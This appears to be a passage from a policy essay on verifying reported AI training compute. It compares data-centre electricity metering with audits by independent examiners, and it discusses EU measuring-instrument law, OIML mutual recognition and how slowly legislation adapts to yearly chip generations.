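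Electricity meters already exist. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that a few standard meters may be enough for a whole data centre, while measuring each chip precisely could require an extra part between every chip and its power supply. Measuring the whole site is less precise because the inspector has to subtract the power used by cooling and other equipment. Suppose a site draws 10 megawatts, of which cooling and other equipment use 3, give or take 10%. The chips then use 7 megawatts, give or take 0.3 megawatts, or 4.3%. That is precise enough to reveal a large undeclared job but not to count operations, because the energy per operation varies so much.

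These two approaches can work together. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight treaty proposals. Four include verification both on the chip and outside it, and the other four include neither. Seven of the eight include on-site inspectors.

A regulator could also adopt the institutions of meter approval without its rules for instruments. Independent examiners would approve a developer's whole method of calculating compute, assign it a risk class, and make unannounced checks of job records and chip inventories. Ofcom's approval of telephone billing systems is a close model. No published proposal appears to recommend WELMEC's risk classes for this purpose.

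The short-term case for this approach is strong. The hardest part of calculating the legal figure is deciding which jobs count, which an auditor can examine and a counter cannot. The approach needs no new silicon, works for chips of every age and can change as quickly as training methods do. Ansari finds that neither the EU, the United States nor Britain has an independent technical way to verify reported training compute, so even an ordinary audit would be an improvement. The approach's weakness is that the auditor would start from the developer's own logs. A developer who falsified them consistently might pass, unless the auditor could compare them with billing records, electricity readings or signed counts.

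### Examiners and mutual recognition

The number of chips should not be a problem. According to the OIML Bulletin (2025), an estimated 345 million instruments under the two EU directives go on sale in Europe every year. The world's stock of 20.2 million frontier AI chips is less than 6% of that. There are also few types of AI chip, so examiners could spend far more time on each type than they do on a type of water meter.

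Finding the examiners would be harder. EU legislators already fear a shortage of examiners for familiar kinds of meter. The laboratories that test smart meter gateways and bank cards under the Common Criteria know more about attacks on chips, so a notified body could use them for the security examination and test the accuracy itself. It would still need the chip maker's source code and counter design. EU law already requires such access for vehicles, but only since a scandal made the need for it obvious.

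Notified bodies rarely publish how long an examination takes. If new chips appeared every year and an examination that started at launch took nine months, the certificate would arrive only three months before the next generation. Requiring approval before sale would delay every new chip. The best solution is probably to certify the counting module separately and reuse it, so that the examiner only has to check how each new chip connects to it.

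Recognition between states would be easiest within the EU, where one certificate is valid in every member state. OIML has 64 member states, including the United States and China, and 63 corresponding states, according to *The three most common needs for training on measurement uncertainty* (2024). But OIML's certificate system does not oblige countries to accept each other's test results. That matters little for a water meter, since an authority with doubts can buy one and test it. A hidden function in a chip is much harder to find, so a rival state would want its own examiners to see the design, and the chip maker's government might forbid that.

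### Slow laws and yearly chips

Vehicle charging shows how slowly the directive adapts. The European Commission stated in 2013 that the directive covered meters for slow and medium-fast charging (NMi, 2023), but the annex on electricity meters had no rules on resetting registers for each customer or on energy losses between the meter and the car. Member states must apply the new annex from October 2028, 15 years after the Commission's statement, and AI chips would go through about 15 generations in that time.

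A compute meter might have to wait for an even larger reform. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive amending Directive 2014/32/EU as regards measuring systems* (2026) calls in a recital for a general revision of Directive 2014/32/EU, including the essential requirements in Annex I. That would be a natural occasion to add new instruments, but a general revision usually takes longer than a limited amendment.

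The directive's slow pace is tolerable only if the annex contains little that will become outdated. The annex could define executed operations, set the error limits and require signed totals. Test workloads, number formats and acceptable designs could go into guides, which WELMEC can revise without new legislation.

Numerical thresholds would become outdated fastest. Ansari estimates that training compute for the largest models doubles about every six months. At that rate, training compute would grow about 200-fold in the nearly four years between the Commission's proposal for the charging amendment and the amendment's date of application.
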